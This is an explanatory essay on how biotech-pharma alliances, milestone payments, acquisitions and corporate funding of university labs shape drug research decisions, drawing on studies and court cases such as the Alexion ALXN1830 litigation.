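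Lerner and Tsai found that alliances that gave the partner most of the control in years of scarce shareholder funding were less successful than others. The difference was statistically significant, which means it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small. *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, a chapter in the 2022 book *The Business of Biotechnology*, describes it as a lower chance of producing a drug that American regulators approved. The published version of the study, co-written with Hilary Shane in 2003, adds that small biotechnology firms appeared to rely more on alliances to fund research in such years, and were more likely to give the partner most of the control. Control could help an alliance if the partner used it to keep a disorganised lab on course.

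Comparing good and bad years has an advantage over comparing rich and poor firms, because no single firm causes a market slump. But a slump can change which firms sign and what they have to offer. Suppose that 20% of strong projects and 10% of weak ones lead to an approved drug, regardless of the contract's terms. If firms with strong projects can wait for the market to recover while firms with weak ones have to sign away control, alliances under partner control will succeed half as often as the others, even though the control itself does no harm.

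Some evidence suggests that selection works in the opposite direction. In a 2011 MIT thesis, *The effects of licensing and equity financing cycles on pharmaceutical development*, Alspaugh found that drugs were more likely to advance from Phase 2 to Phase 3 if small firms had licensed them when shareholder funding was scarcest. Small firms may keep their best drugs when they can afford to and license them out only when money is short. Or large companies may be good at judging quality and choose the best drugs when small firms have no other source of money.

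Under either explanation, the drugs that enter alliances in bad years are better. If that was also true of Lerner and Tsai's 200 agreements, the alliances formed in bad years did worse despite starting with better drugs, and partner control may have been more harmful than it appears from the simple comparison. However, Alspaugh compared licensing periods, not contract terms, and many drugs that reach Phase 3 never win approval.

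It is also unclear how much bad years increase a partner's power over research. Lerner and Merges found almost no correlation between how many of the 25 rights a partner held and how much biotechnology firms had raised from shareholders in the previous quarter. They did find a correlation for the five rights they considered most important for managing an alliance, which cover clinical trials, manufacturing and marketing. A firm that signed in a bad year may therefore have lost control over its drug's later development but still chosen its own research questions.

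### Research that never started

An alliance can succeed while the firm's other research suffers. If a partner persuaded a firm to move its best scientists from basic research to the partner's drug, the drug might be more likely to win approval. A study of approvals would then count the alliance as a success, even though the partner had redirected the firm's research in the way critics fear.

The American studies also start from signed contracts, so they leave out deals that research firms turned down and projects that scientists decided not to propose because the partner would own the results. Finding those projects would require the firms' internal records, such as early proposals and lists of who worked on what before and after signing.

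Even with good records, counting approvals could understate how much a company interfered with its partner's research. Ciba-Geigy's representatives approved most of the outside projects that ALZA's scientists put to them, but the scientists knew how long approval took, and some may have had ideas that they never thought worth submitting.

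## Do milestone payments distort research decisions?

Milestone payments give a research firm a reason to keep developing a drug even when it looks weak. Ciba-Geigy tried to steer ALZA's research by putting its own people on review panels, but milestone payments can influence a firm without any such supervision. The harm depends mainly on who pays for the next trial and who knows how likely the drug is to succeed.

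### What milestones reward

Development milestones reward steps such as starting a trial or winning approval, while commercial milestones reward sales. A company controls whether it starts a trial, but not whether its drug is approved or reaches $1 billion in sales. A payment for starting Phase 3 partly rewards good Phase 2 results, but the company can also earn it by going ahead after poor ones.

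A small early payment can be worth more to a firm than a much larger later one. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) cites an analysis of 9,704 drug projects between 2011 and 2020. About 29% of drugs passed Phase 2, 58% passed Phase 3 and 91% passed the final regulatory review, so a drug entering Phase 2 had about a 15% chance of approval. For a firm about to start Phase 2, a $100 million payment on approval is therefore worth about $15 million, and less after allowing for the years of waiting. A $20 million payment for starting the trial is worth more and arrives almost at once.

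### How much of the headline price is paid

Companies often announce a deal at its maximum value, which includes every possible milestone payment. People in the industry call these uncertain sums "biobucks". The best recent figures come from SRS Acquiom, a financial services company that tracks what buyers pay after they acquire life-science companies. Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise* reports that 128 drug and biotechnology deals had at least one milestone due by mid-2025. Of the 609 milestones in those deals, the sellers achieved 22% and missed 73%, and the rest were pending.

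Buyers had paid a similar share of the money, $6.5 billion of the $34.8 billion due, or 19%, according to BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008*. The lower figure in that title also covers medical devices and diagnostics, and appears to include milestones not yet due. Some of the largest sums are also the hardest to earn. In an earlier SRS Acquiom report that Fierce Biotech covered, $15.3 billion of roughly $25 billion in possible commercial milestones depended on sales of at least $1 billion.

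These figures are for acquisitions, in which the buyer takes over the whole company and makes later decisions itself. The percentages could differ for alliances, though most drugs fail under either arrangement. For licensing and collaboration deals, Goodwin's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that upfront payments and development milestones made up a larger share of the value of early-stage deals in 2025. These two kinds of payment may affect research differently, because the firm keeps an upfront payment whatever it does next but earns a development milestone only if it continues the work.

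### A trial that should not run

Suppose a drug trial costs $40 million and has a 20% chance of success, and a successful drug would be worth $150 million. The trial returns $30 million on average, so a research firm and its partner would together lose an average of $10 million by running it. Now suppose the partner pays for the trial and owns the drug, and the research firm receives $20 million when the trial starts. The firm gains $20 million whatever the result, so it will argue for running the trial.

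If the firm is paid only when the drug succeeds, its average gain falls to $4 million, but it still has nothing to lose, so it has no reason to recommend stopping when there is only one drug. The change does help if the firm has to choose between two drugs, because it then prefers the one with better odds.

If the companies share the cost and the value equally, each would lose $5 million on average (0.2 × $75 million − $20 million = −$5 million), so both want to stop.

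| Arrangement | Research firm's average gain | Partner's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner pays for the trial, and the firm gets $20 million at the start | $20 million | −$30 million | −$10 million |
| Partner pays for the trial, and the firm gets $20 million on success | $4 million | −$14 million | −$10 million |
| Equal shares of cost and value | −$5 million | −$5 million | −$10 million |

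The partner loses money in every row, so it would refuse to run the trial if it knew the odds and was free to stop. The milestone leads to a bad trial only if the partner has promised to continue or relies on the firm's view of the data. If the firm persuaded the partner that the chance of success was 50%, the partner would expect to make $15 million even after paying the milestone, and would go ahead.

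The same milestone can also prevent a good trial. If both companies know that the chance of success is 30%, the trial is worth $5 million to them together. But the partner has to pay the $20 million milestone as well as the cost of the trial, so it would lose $15 million by continuing. The companies could solve this by renegotiating the milestone to $3 million, for example, which would leave both better off than cancelling the trial.

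Equal sharing leads to the right decision in both cases, but the research firm needs $20 million to pay its half, and many firms sign alliances because they don't have that much money. Galapagos had enough, and because it paid for its own early trials, it had much more reason to drop a weak drug than the firm in the example.

### Small firms and weak drugs

Economists have mostly studied incentives related to milestone payments, not the payments themselves. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) examined whether managers of small firms are too slow to give up on their only drug. They followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. Of these, 96 belonged to early-stage firms, defined as those with annual revenue below $30 million, and 139 belonged to mature firms.

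| | Early-stage firms | Mature companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that started Phase 2 within two years | 61.4% | 45.3% |
| Phase 2 patients whose tumours shrank | 6% | 12% |
| Of the drugs that started Phase 2 within two years: | | |
| Started Phase 3 within three more years | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| Won US approval | 8.5% | 28.6% |

The small firms took more drugs into Phase 2, but those drugs did worse there. Guedj and Scharfstein argue that a manager who abandons a firm's only drug may lose the firm as well, whereas a manager at a large company can move on to another project. They found little sign that small firms were taking bigger risks for bigger rewards. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and the few that small firms brought to market sold less than those of mature companies.

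Large companies might simply be better at running trials, which is how *Productivity in Pharmaceutical Biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2003) interprets a similar pattern. But inexperience doesn't easily explain why the small firms with the most cash had the worst record. They took about 76% of their drugs into Phase 2, and only one of those 31 drugs reached Phase 3. Small firms with less cash behaved more like mature companies, probably because they had to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial.

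Milestones do not seem to have been the main cause. About 62% of the small firms' drugs were part of an alliance at Phase 1, and these were about as likely to enter Phase 2 as those the firms developed alone. This is only weak evidence, because milestones may have made the research firms keener to continue while their partners offset this by blocking some of the worst trials.

### Alliance drugs and in-house drugs

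Guedj also compared drugs that large companies developed in alliances with drugs they developed alone. According to Guedj and Scharfstein, he found that large companies were more likely to take a drug from Phase 1 into Phase 2 when they were developing it with a small firm. Arora and colleagues, in *A breath of fresh air* (2009), cite Guedj's 2005 paper *Ownership vs. contract* for the finding that licensed drugs were less successful than in-house ones.

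We would expect these two results if alliances kept weak drugs in development. Milestone payments could be the cause, but so could a diligence obligation, a contractual duty to pursue development that a company doesn't have for its own projects.

Other studies found that alliance drugs do better. Danzon and colleagues found that these drugs were more likely to succeed in Phases 2 and 3, particularly when a large company held the licence. Da Rin and colleagues examined 3,802 projects at 42 large drug companies between 2006 and 2020 and found an overall success rate of 13.6% for licensed drugs and 5.3% for in-house drugs.

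Part of this gap probably comes from selection. When the deals were signed, industry analysts gave the licensed drugs a better chance of approval than similar in-house drugs, so the companies seem to have licensed good ones. These studies also measure success in a way that could hide harm from milestones. Da Rin and colleagues count a drug as having succeeded in a clinical phase if it moves on to the next, which is often the step that a milestone rewards. If milestones pushed weak drugs into Phase 3, the Phase 2 success rate would rise, and the damage would appear only later. However, licensed drugs also did better in Phase 3, so any such damage was smaller than the benefit of choosing good drugs.

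Alliances may still be slow to stop failing projects. *Firm Boundaries, Technological Relevance, and the Rate of Project Development* (2005), a study of 2,114 drug projects between 1980 and 2003, found that alliance drugs succeeded more often but that alliances spent longer on the drugs that failed. Milestone payments are one possible reason, but two companies may also take longer than one to agree that a drug has failed.

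### Bonuses for progress

The closest evidence on paying for progress comes from inside drug companies. Da Rin and colleagues found that in 2000, 14% of the large companies they studied tied executives' pay to research goals, such as the number of drugs that moved to the next phase. By 2020, 69% did. After companies introduced these bonuses, their in-house drugs did worse in Phase 2 relative to their licensed drugs. Results showed no clear downward trend beforehand, which makes it less likely that companies introduced the bonuses in response to poor results.

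The bonuses had no such effect in Phase 1 or Phase 3. Da Rin and colleagues argue that a research team knows much more than its superiors when a drug is about to enter Phase 2. By Phase 3, everyone can see far more trial data, and the cost is high enough that senior managers look closely. This matches the example above, in which the milestone causes a bad trial only if the partner doesn't know the real odds.

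Drug companies have noticed this problem themselves. Hal Barron, then head of research at GSK, said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." AstraZeneca reviewed 28 of its projects that had failed in Phase 2 trials because the drug did not work, and concluded that five had entered those trials on weak evidence. It suggested that yearly targets for the number of drugs advanced might be one reason.

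A manager's bonus and a milestone payment reward the same step, but the milestone payment goes to another firm. Da Rin and colleagues note that milestones give the firm that invented a drug a reason to push for the next phase. But they expected milestones to make the partner more careful too, because it has to pay each time the drug advances. The success rate of licensed drugs stayed roughly constant after companies introduced the manager bonuses.

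### The preference for short trials

Milestones could also affect which diseases a firm studies, since some projects reach the next payment much sooner than others. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that cancer research strongly favours short projects, although the paper studied patents and the length of trials, not milestones. A cancer trial normally has to show that patients live longer, which takes many years if most of them would survive anyway. Results from two prostate cancer trials were published in 2011. A company paid for the one on advanced cancer, which took three years, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the one on early cancer, which took 18.

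Budish and colleagues counted trials in a registry covering 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom survive for five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70% of whom survive that long. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Evidence from blood cancers suggests that the length of trials, rather than a lack of good ideas for treatment, explains much of why early cancers have fewer trials. Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers, for which regulators accept measures such as blood cell counts, so a trial does not have to wait to see how long patients live. Among these cancers, higher survival did not go with fewer trials, as it did among other cancers.

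Companies also avoided long trials more than public funders did. When five-year survival was ten percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Budish and colleagues offer two explanations: companies may be too impatient, and long trials use up years of protected sales because a patent usually starts when a company discovers a drug.

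Both explanations apply to companies that have no partner. Milestones could add to the tilt toward quick projects by paying for them sooner. But they could reduce it, because a firm working on a slow project would receive some money years before it had anything to sell.

### Funding that tolerates failure

A partner that pays by milestones rewards early progress and can leave if there is none. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studies nearly the opposite approach in university biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit, typically funds a scientist for five years, usually renews the funding at least once, and lets the scientist change direction at any time. The standard NIH grant funds a specified project for three to five years, and reviewers are much less forgiving of failure at renewal.

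Mario Capecchi's experience shows what can go wrong with the second approach. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised him to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his grant if it failed. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

One success story proves little, and HHMI picks scientists who are already outstanding, so a simple comparison would give the funding credit for their talent. Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this selection in three ways:

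- They compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, then removed people who had no good match in the other group. This left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.
- They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists in characteristics such as earlier high-impact papers, federal funding and career age.
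- They compared changes in each scientist's output, so that fixed differences in ability would cancel out.

The study's preferred estimate is that HHMI funding increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, and they moved further from their earlier topics. The gap in output appeared only four or five years after the appointment, so a funder that judged the scientists after three years would have missed it.

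The method cannot rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people who were about to try something new. HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. Because HHMI offers long funding, freedom and detailed feedback together, the study cannot separate their effects. It also did not examine milestones.

An HHMI scientist could abandon a failing idea and keep the funding, while the manager of a firm with one drug could lose everything by abandoning it. So the small firms with plenty of cash did not go wrong by tolerating failure in the way HHMI did. Milestones for a single drug put a research firm in a position closer to the manager's, because the payments stop if the drug is abandoned.

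### Why partners use them anyway

The strongest reason for paying in stages is that most drugs fail. Da Rin and colleagues cite an estimate that Phase 1 costs about $30 million on average, Phase 2 $70 million and Phase 3 $310 million. A partner that committed to all three would spend $410 million, while one that stopped after any failure would spend about $113 million on average, given the success rates cited earlier. Milestones limit what the partner pays the research firm in the same way. Some investors in AI labs also spread their payments over time.

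Milestones can also bring in money that a firm would not otherwise get. Suppose a firm thinks its drug has a 30% chance of approval and wants at least $25 million for it, while a drug company puts the chance at 10% and will pay no more than $15 million upfront. They can't agree on an upfront price, but both would accept a $100 million payment on approval because, by their own estimates, it is worth an average of $30 million to the firm and costs the drug company an average of $10 million.

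An offer like this also helps the drug company judge the drug, because a firm that privately thought the chance of success was 10% would turn it down. The company learns much less from offering a payment for starting a trial, since a firm with a weak drug can earn that too.

It is less clear that milestones stop failing projects. Each one gives the partner a reason to ask whether the next step is worth the money, which may be why licensed drugs held up better than in-house drugs after companies introduced bonuses. But alliances spent longer on drugs that failed, and small firms were about as likely to take their cancer drugs into Phase 2 with a partner as without one. A partner can stop a weak drug at a milestone only if it knows the drug is weak, and much of its information comes from the firm that would receive the payment.

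## Why do partners drop research lines, and what becomes of them?

A partner may stop a project because the data are bad, because its own strategy has changed, or because the new product would compete with one it already sells. Bad data would give any owner a reason to stop, so only the other two reasons count as research steering. They come from the partner's business, and another owner with the same data, enough money and no other products would have carried on.

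The reasons are often hard to tell apart from outside. A company that owes milestone payments may prefer to blame the data, since a contract is more likely to excuse it for dropping a drug that looks unsafe. The reasons can also overlap. A company with a limited budget may drop a drug with a 15% chance of success because another has a 25% chance. The first drug's data partly explain the decision, but a company with only that drug would have continued.

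### Repligen and Eli Lilly

In May 1992 the biotechnology firm Repligen and the drug company Eli Lilly formed an alliance to develop an antibody against inflammation after heart attacks. The work was very early, but Lerner and Merges report that the lead drug reached human trials in thirteen months. Lilly extended the project in June 1995, then withdrew three months later, citing shifting internal priorities.

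Repligen negotiated good terms with Lilly, but none of them could make Lilly stay. Repligen kept much of the control over the lead drug's development, although Lilly closely reviewed any side projects and controlled the marketing. Repligen also accepted a lower royalty in return for keeping the manufacturing rights, unless it ran into severe difficulties with regulators. It was to receive 5% of sales as a royalty and about 15% for supplying the drug, which was more than it expected to spend on making it. On sales of $100 million a year, that would have been about $20 million before manufacturing costs.

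Lilly's explanation suggests a change of strategy, and the company probably would not have extended the project in June if it had already seen poor results. But new results could have arrived over the summer, and a company could use a phrase like "internal priorities" whether it dropped a project because of strategy or poor results.

### A new drug that competes with an old one

Suppose a new drug would earn $120 million and cost $60 million to develop. An independent owner would gain $60 million by developing it. Now suppose a partner holds the rights and already sells a drug for the same disease, and the new drug would reduce the old drug's earnings by $80 million. The new drug would add only $40 million to the partner's earnings, so the partner would lose $20 million by developing it. Economists call this the replacement effect, which goes back to Kenneth Arrow's work in 1962.

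The same figures show why the partner might buy the rights in the first place. If an independent firm developed the new drug, the partner would lose $80 million from its old one. The partner could instead pay the firm $65 million for the rights and leave the new drug undeveloped, which would deprive patients of a treatment. The firm would be $5 million better off than if it had developed the drug, and the partner would be $15 million better off than if it had faced the competition.

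The partner would go ahead if its experience allowed it to develop the drug for less than $40 million, or if several other companies sold drugs for the disease, because the new drug would then take most of its sales from them. If the partner's own loss were only $20 million, for example, it would gain $40 million. The partner would also have little reason to hold back if the patent on its old drug were about to expire, since cheap copies would soon take those sales anyway.

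Royalties give the lab a reason to work on the new drug, but they also make shelving it more attractive to the partner. If the partner owed the lab $24 million in royalties on the drug, developing it would leave the partner $44 million worse off instead of $20 million.

However, shelving protects the old drug only while nobody else can develop the new one. If the partner returned the rights, the lab could take the new drug to another company, and the partner could still lose its $80 million. A partner that wants to protect a product therefore has reason to keep the rights without using them, while one that has only changed its strategy has much less reason to keep them.

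### Buying a project to end it

Questcor, an American drug company, had a monopoly on one type of hormone drug. Its product, Acthar, treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the US development rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The FTC alleged in a complaint that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge to its Acthar monopoly".

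In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) use this case to introduce a study that followed 16,015 drug projects begun by 4,637 firms between 1989 and 2010. Other companies bought the firms behind about 22% of these projects. Nearly a quarter of the purchased projects overlapped with the buyer's own, meaning that the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same condition by the same biological mechanism.

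They then checked each year before and after the purchase for signs of development, such as a new trial or patent application. Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development after the purchase than projects whose buyers had no similar drug. Most of the difference came from projects that stopped at once and never restarted. They found no sign that buyers were merely slower to develop the overlapping projects.

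Disappointing drug results do not easily explain this. Before the purchase, overlapping projects had been progressing at about the same rate as the others, and the firms that owned them did not sell for lower prices on average. The result also held for firms with only one drug, so buyers keeping only the best of several drugs cannot fully explain it.

The fall in development was concentrated where few other drugs competed and where the buyer's patent still had a long time to run, which is when the buyer has most to lose from a new drug. A company that already has a similar drug might also be better at spotting which new ones will fail, but that would not explain this pattern.

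The prices paid also suggest that some buyers intended to shut down the overlapping projects they bought. Purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below the value at which companies must notify the FTC, while other purchases did not. The overlapping projects bought just below that threshold were much less likely to reach the market.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, in which the buyer acquired a firm to end a rival project. That would be about 46 to 63 pharmaceutical acquisitions a year. They inferred the buyers' motives from what happened to the drugs, so the share is less certain than the fall in development.

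The estimate does not carry over directly to licences. An acquisition gives fuller control than a licence, which may cover only one territory or use, and it leaves no separate research firm to ask for the rights back. Suppressing a rival drug should therefore be harder through a licence, although Questcor's purchase of the American rights to Synacthen shows that a company does not always need to buy the firm. However, a licensee can save on royalties by shelving a drug, while a company that has already paid the full price for a firm cannot.

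The two kinds of deal could also influence which projects firms choose before anyone signs. In the example above, a large company would pay up to $80 million for a drug that is worth $60 million to an independent owner. A firm that hopes to sell itself therefore has a reason to choose projects that threaten someone's existing product, while a lab that expects to depend on royalties has a reason to avoid them. Cunningham and colleagues consider the overall effect of killer acquisitions on society ambiguous because the prospect of a sale may encourage firms to start more projects but may also distort which ones they choose.

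### Alexion and ALXN1830

Companies rarely publish the discussions that lead them to drop a drug. An exception is ALXN1830, an antibody for rare diseases in which the immune system attacks healthy cells. Alexion, an American drug company, acquired it in 2018 by buying its developer, Syntimmune, for $400 million upfront and up to $800 million in milestone payments. Alexion promised that for seven years it would use commercially reasonable efforts to reach the milestones, and the contract defined those efforts by what similar companies would typically do.

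Syntimmune's former shareholders sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, and the judge, Morgan Zurn, sets out the history of the drug, ALXN1830, in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2024). Alexion had promised investors it would launch ten products by 2023. In April 2020, after contamination had spoiled most of the drug's supply and the pandemic had halted its trials, Alexion moved much of its funding to products that could meet that deadline. When new supplies arrived in September, Alexion could not start the next trial because nobody had prepared the plan for it.

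Zurn held that this change of strategy broke the contract, because a similar company without Alexion's target would not have made such a drastic cut. But the shareholders could not prove that the delay had cost them any milestone payments, so they won nothing for it.

The programme had recovered by the summer of 2021, when Alexion was preparing two Phase 2 trials and had chosen two more diseases to study. In July AstraZeneca, a much larger drug company, bought Alexion, having promised $500 million in recurring savings from the merger. Alexion began to review all its programmes, and within three weeks it paused one of the Phase 2 trials, which was about to treat its first patient.

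In September, early results from a trial in healthy volunteers showed that many had made antibodies against the drug, as had happened in earlier trials. By the next day, the prevailing view inside Alexion was that development would stop, though the company had not made a final decision. In November, more data showed the drug building up in volunteers' blood for reasons that nobody understood. An outside immunologist hired by Alexion reviewed the results and concluded that development could continue. The leader of the drug's medical team wrote in his notes that the team "believes in the science and in the program". Senior managers ended the programme in December, giving the trial data as the main reason.

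Zurn rejected that reason. No volunteer had suffered a serious side effect, and the drug had reduced the target antibodies by more than Alexion needed. The build-up in the blood posed only a hypothetical risk, and a similar company would have run another trial to study it. ALXN1830 was not the strongest drug of its type and would have been the fifth to reach the market, but Alexion expected to be first in the two diseases it had recently chosen. Its competitors were continuing with similar drugs.

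Zurn concluded that the decision was "influenced, motivated by, or driven by" AstraZeneca's pursuit of merger savings. That wording does not specify how much the savings mattered relative to other factors. The shareholders had also argued that Alexion made its decision in September and then created a paper trail to justify it. They pointed to an email in which a manager wrote that, for reasons his colleague knew, they should not say one trial was ending because of "prioritization". Zurn thought the email might suggest a pretext but did not prove one.

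The case shows that a business decision can affect how a company interprets its data. Alexion put the drug's chance of approval for thyroid eye disease at 30% before the trial results and cut it to 10% afterwards. Zurn gave the lower figure little weight because the estimates were subjective and the antibody response Alexion cited was not new.

The Syntimmune case also shows that a research firm cannot foresee all the pressures on its partner. The firm's owners chose to sell to Alexion, but the savings target came from a company that bought Alexion almost three years later.

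### What the rulings cost Alexion

Zurn awarded the shareholders $130 million for a milestone that the drug had already reached. In a second opinion under the same title, Zurn (2025) added $180.9 million, plus interest, for the seven remaining milestones. These would have paid $670 million in total, but the drug might never have reached them, so Zurn multiplied each payment by its probability. For example, $120 million was due when the first patient received the drug in the kind of late trial that can support approval. Zurn put the chance of this at 71.5%, which made the payment worth $85.8 million, or $75.5 million after allowing for the wait. To set these probabilities, Zurn started from Alexion's own estimates from before the trial results.

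The shareholders also claimed that Alexion had ended the programme mainly to avoid paying them. Zurn left this undecided because it would not have changed the damages.

Later rulings have adjusted the sums but not the finding about the programme. In May 2026 Zurn held that Syntimmune had broken its own promise about the quality of the drug supplies it sold to Alexion, and in July she confirmed that Alexion should recover about $12 million for the breach. In an August letter, Zurn (2026) settled how to calculate the interest, but the court had not yet entered its final order.

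Delaware's highest court took a similar view of such promises in a separate case. In January it largely upheld a ruling that Johnson & Johnson had failed to make commercially reasonable efforts to reach milestones after buying the surgical robotics company Auris Health, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026).

Damages of this kind weaken only some of the reasons for dropping a drug. If a company has to pay the average value of the milestones whether or not it continues, it can't save that money by stopping, but it still saves the cost of the trials and protects any product the drug would have competed with. The damages go to the former shareholders and don't pay for any research. Zurn's first ruling came almost three years after Alexion ended the programme.

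### After the partner stops

When a company buys a research firm and closes its project, it seems to make little use of what the firm learned. Cunningham and colleagues compared the chemistry of the purchased drugs with that of the buyers' later projects and found no sign that the buyers had built on those drugs. Buyers were also no more likely to cite the patents of projects they had ended. Only 22% of the purchased firms' inventors eventually worked for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive than before. The other inventors could take their knowledge elsewhere, though the buyer kept the patents.

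In an alliance, the research firm usually survives and may regain its rights under the contract. It can then continue the research alone or look for another partner, but it may also have lost its main source of income. Before the Lilly alliance, analysts had worried that Repligen would face financial pressure if an earlier partner, Merck, ended its agreement.

Companies seldom announce that they have dropped a drug, so counting how many dropped drugs find a new owner is difficult. Companies reported ending only 14% of the projects that Cunningham and colleagues followed, although earlier research implies that more than 80% of drug projects fail. A count based on announcements would miss most of the drugs that companies dropped quietly, and could make revival look more common than it is.

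A firm that recovers its rights also has to explain to investors why its partner left. Suppose the next trial would cost $80 million and a successful drug would be worth $400 million. Suppose also that a drug has a 5% chance of success if the partner dropped it because of bad data, and a 25% chance if the partner dropped it for strategic reasons. The first kind is worth $20 million on average and the second $100 million. An investor who can't tell them apart and thinks they are equally common will value each drug at $60 million and refuse to fund any of them, including the second kind, which is worth more than the trial would cost.

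If the investor believed that four in five partners had left for strategic reasons, the average chance would rise to 21% and the average value to $84 million. The investor would then fund the drugs, including some bad ones. In either case, the firm gains little by saying that its partner changed strategy, because a firm with a bad drug would say the same. It needs the clinical trial data, and ideally the partner's own analysis of them. In Alexion's case, the evidence about motive came from a court trial with more than 3,400 exhibits, and few investors could gather that much evidence.

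When a partner drops a research line because of a temporary change in strategy, the delay can also make the line not worth restarting. In early 2019 Alexion expected ALXN1830 to be the first drug of its type for one blood disease and the third for a muscle disease. By June 2021, after the supply problems, the pandemic and the funding cut, it expected to be third and fifth. The drug had patent protection until 2036, and Alexion's last plans implied a first American approval in 2028, leaving about eight years of protected sales. A new owner that restarted the same plan three years late would have about five years of protected sales and would still have to pay for the same trials.

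## What happens to basic research when a company has first claim on it?

University deals are the closest test of how a company's first claim affects basic research. A biotechnology firm is usually trying to make a drug before it finds a partner, so its interest in products reveals little about the partner's influence. Most professors have no product to sell, so if they switch from studying how plant cells work to improving a crop soon after a company starts funding them, the company is more likely to be the cause.

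Two things weaken the test. Tenured professors keep their jobs if a sponsor leaves, so they can ignore its wishes more easily than a small firm can. Companies may also choose to fund scientists whose work was already moving toward the companies' interests.

### Scripps and Sandoz

In December 1992 the Swiss drug company Sandoz agreed to pay the Scripps Research Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, $300 million over ten years starting in 1997. In return, Sandoz got a right of first refusal on Scripps's discoveries. The Los Angeles Times article *Scripps Signs $300-Million Agreement* (1992) quotes a Scripps official who called this a "right to look over our shoulder".

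The NIH, which paid for much of Scripps's research, wanted to know how unusual the deal was, so it collected 375 agreements between companies and the institutions it funded. According to NIH's *Panel Report of the Forum on Sponsored Research Agreements* (1994), the company paid for a single project, a restricted field or the work of one or two scientists in 331 of them. The other 44 covered a large part of an institution, but most of these limited the company's rights to particular projects or fields.

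Sandoz's deal with Scripps was almost three times the size of the next largest and gave Sandoz first rights to license virtually everything Scripps invented, for up to 20 years. Sandoz was the only company in the sample with seats on the institution's board, and the only one that could see reports of inventions before the NIH did. It could also move an unfinished project from a Scripps laboratory to its own facilities anywhere in the world. This last right would have affected research most directly, because Sandoz could have used it to end Scripps's part in a line of work.

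NIH director Bernadine Healy told Congress that the deal "impinges on the freedom of scientific inquiry". She said it departed from the principles of the Bayh-Dole Act, a 1980 law that lets institutions own what they invent with federal money. At a hearing that BioWorld covered, she warned that a few companies could lock up the major research universities, and a Scripps department chairman denied most of her claims about the contract.

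One NIH official thought the deal was probably legal, according to BioCentury's *Blanket contracts in jeopardy* (1993). But the NIH could still pressure Scripps through its grants. Holzman, reporting for BioWorld, wrote that the NIH would restrict all future grants to Scripps unless Sandoz addressed the agency's concerns by July 1993. The two sides began renegotiating that summer.

Under the final terms, Sandoz would pay $20 million a year for five years, with an option to extend for another five. Pink Sheet's *Scripps/Sandoz Finalized $100 Mil. Agreement Slated to Take Effect in 1997* reports that $13 million of the annual payment was general funding and $7 million was for specific work, compared with $18 million and $12 million in the original agreement. General funding fell by $5 million a year but rose from 60% to 65% of the total. Sandoz also got less control over Scripps and its scientists.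 BioCentury's *The changes in Scripps-Sandoz* (1994) reports that former critics called the new deal a model.

The parties rewrote the contract before it took effect, so nobody can know how the original rights would have affected Scripps's research. But the episode shows that a respected institute was willing to sign such terms, and that pressure from its main public funder was needed to change them.

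### Novartis and Berkeley

In 1998 the University of California, Berkeley held an auction to find a corporate partner for its plant geneticists. The Swiss company Novartis won, agreeing to pay $25 million over five years, and the deal ran its full term. It was unusual because it covered a whole department, plant and microbial biology, according to California Healthline's *NOVARTIS*. GMWatch carried a press report that put Novartis's contribution at about 30% of the department's research budget.

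Novartis received the first right to negotiate licences on 30% to 40% of the department's discoveries. The university kept the patents and would collect royalties. Novartis had two of the five seats on the committee that divided the money among projects, so the university's members could outvote it. The scientists gained access to Novartis's private gene databases.

Critics feared that the company would pull the department towards commercial work and delay publications. Berkeley's faculty senate commissioned an outside review led by the Michigan State University sociologist Lawrence Busch. The review, which reported in 2004, found little direct harm. Gutierrez and Altieri (2004), two Berkeley critics of the deal, acknowledged its assurance that the agreement had "minimal direct impacts on the university" in *Reflections on the Berkeley-Novartis report*. The review still advised Berkeley to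 avoid such deals in future, according to a San Francisco Chronicle headline that IPBiz (2004) reproduces.

Novartis had the right to review papers before publication, including those by graduate students. While the deal was still running, Kreeger reported in *The Scientist* that many students said the company had not interfered with their papers or slowed their work. Some were angry, though, that the university had signed away rights to their work without asking them.

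Novartis does not seem to have gained much either. BioSpace's *MSU Group Reviews Berkeley Venture Into Brave New Science Funding World* says the deal probably brought the company more grief than it was worth. Syngenta, which had taken over Novartis's agricultural business, chose not to renew the deal and gave no reason. A press report on CropChoice says people presumed that opposition to genetically modified crops outside the United States had led Syngenta to cut back this kind of research.

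The review did find one serious problem. Berkeley denied tenure to Ignacio Chapela, an ecologist who had opposed the deal, and the reviewers had "little doubt" that the agreement had played a role, according to FoundSF's *UC Berkeley*. The university reversed the decision in 2005. A sponsor's money can evidently affect the career of someone who received none of it, an effect that the economic models of payment and ownership do not cover.

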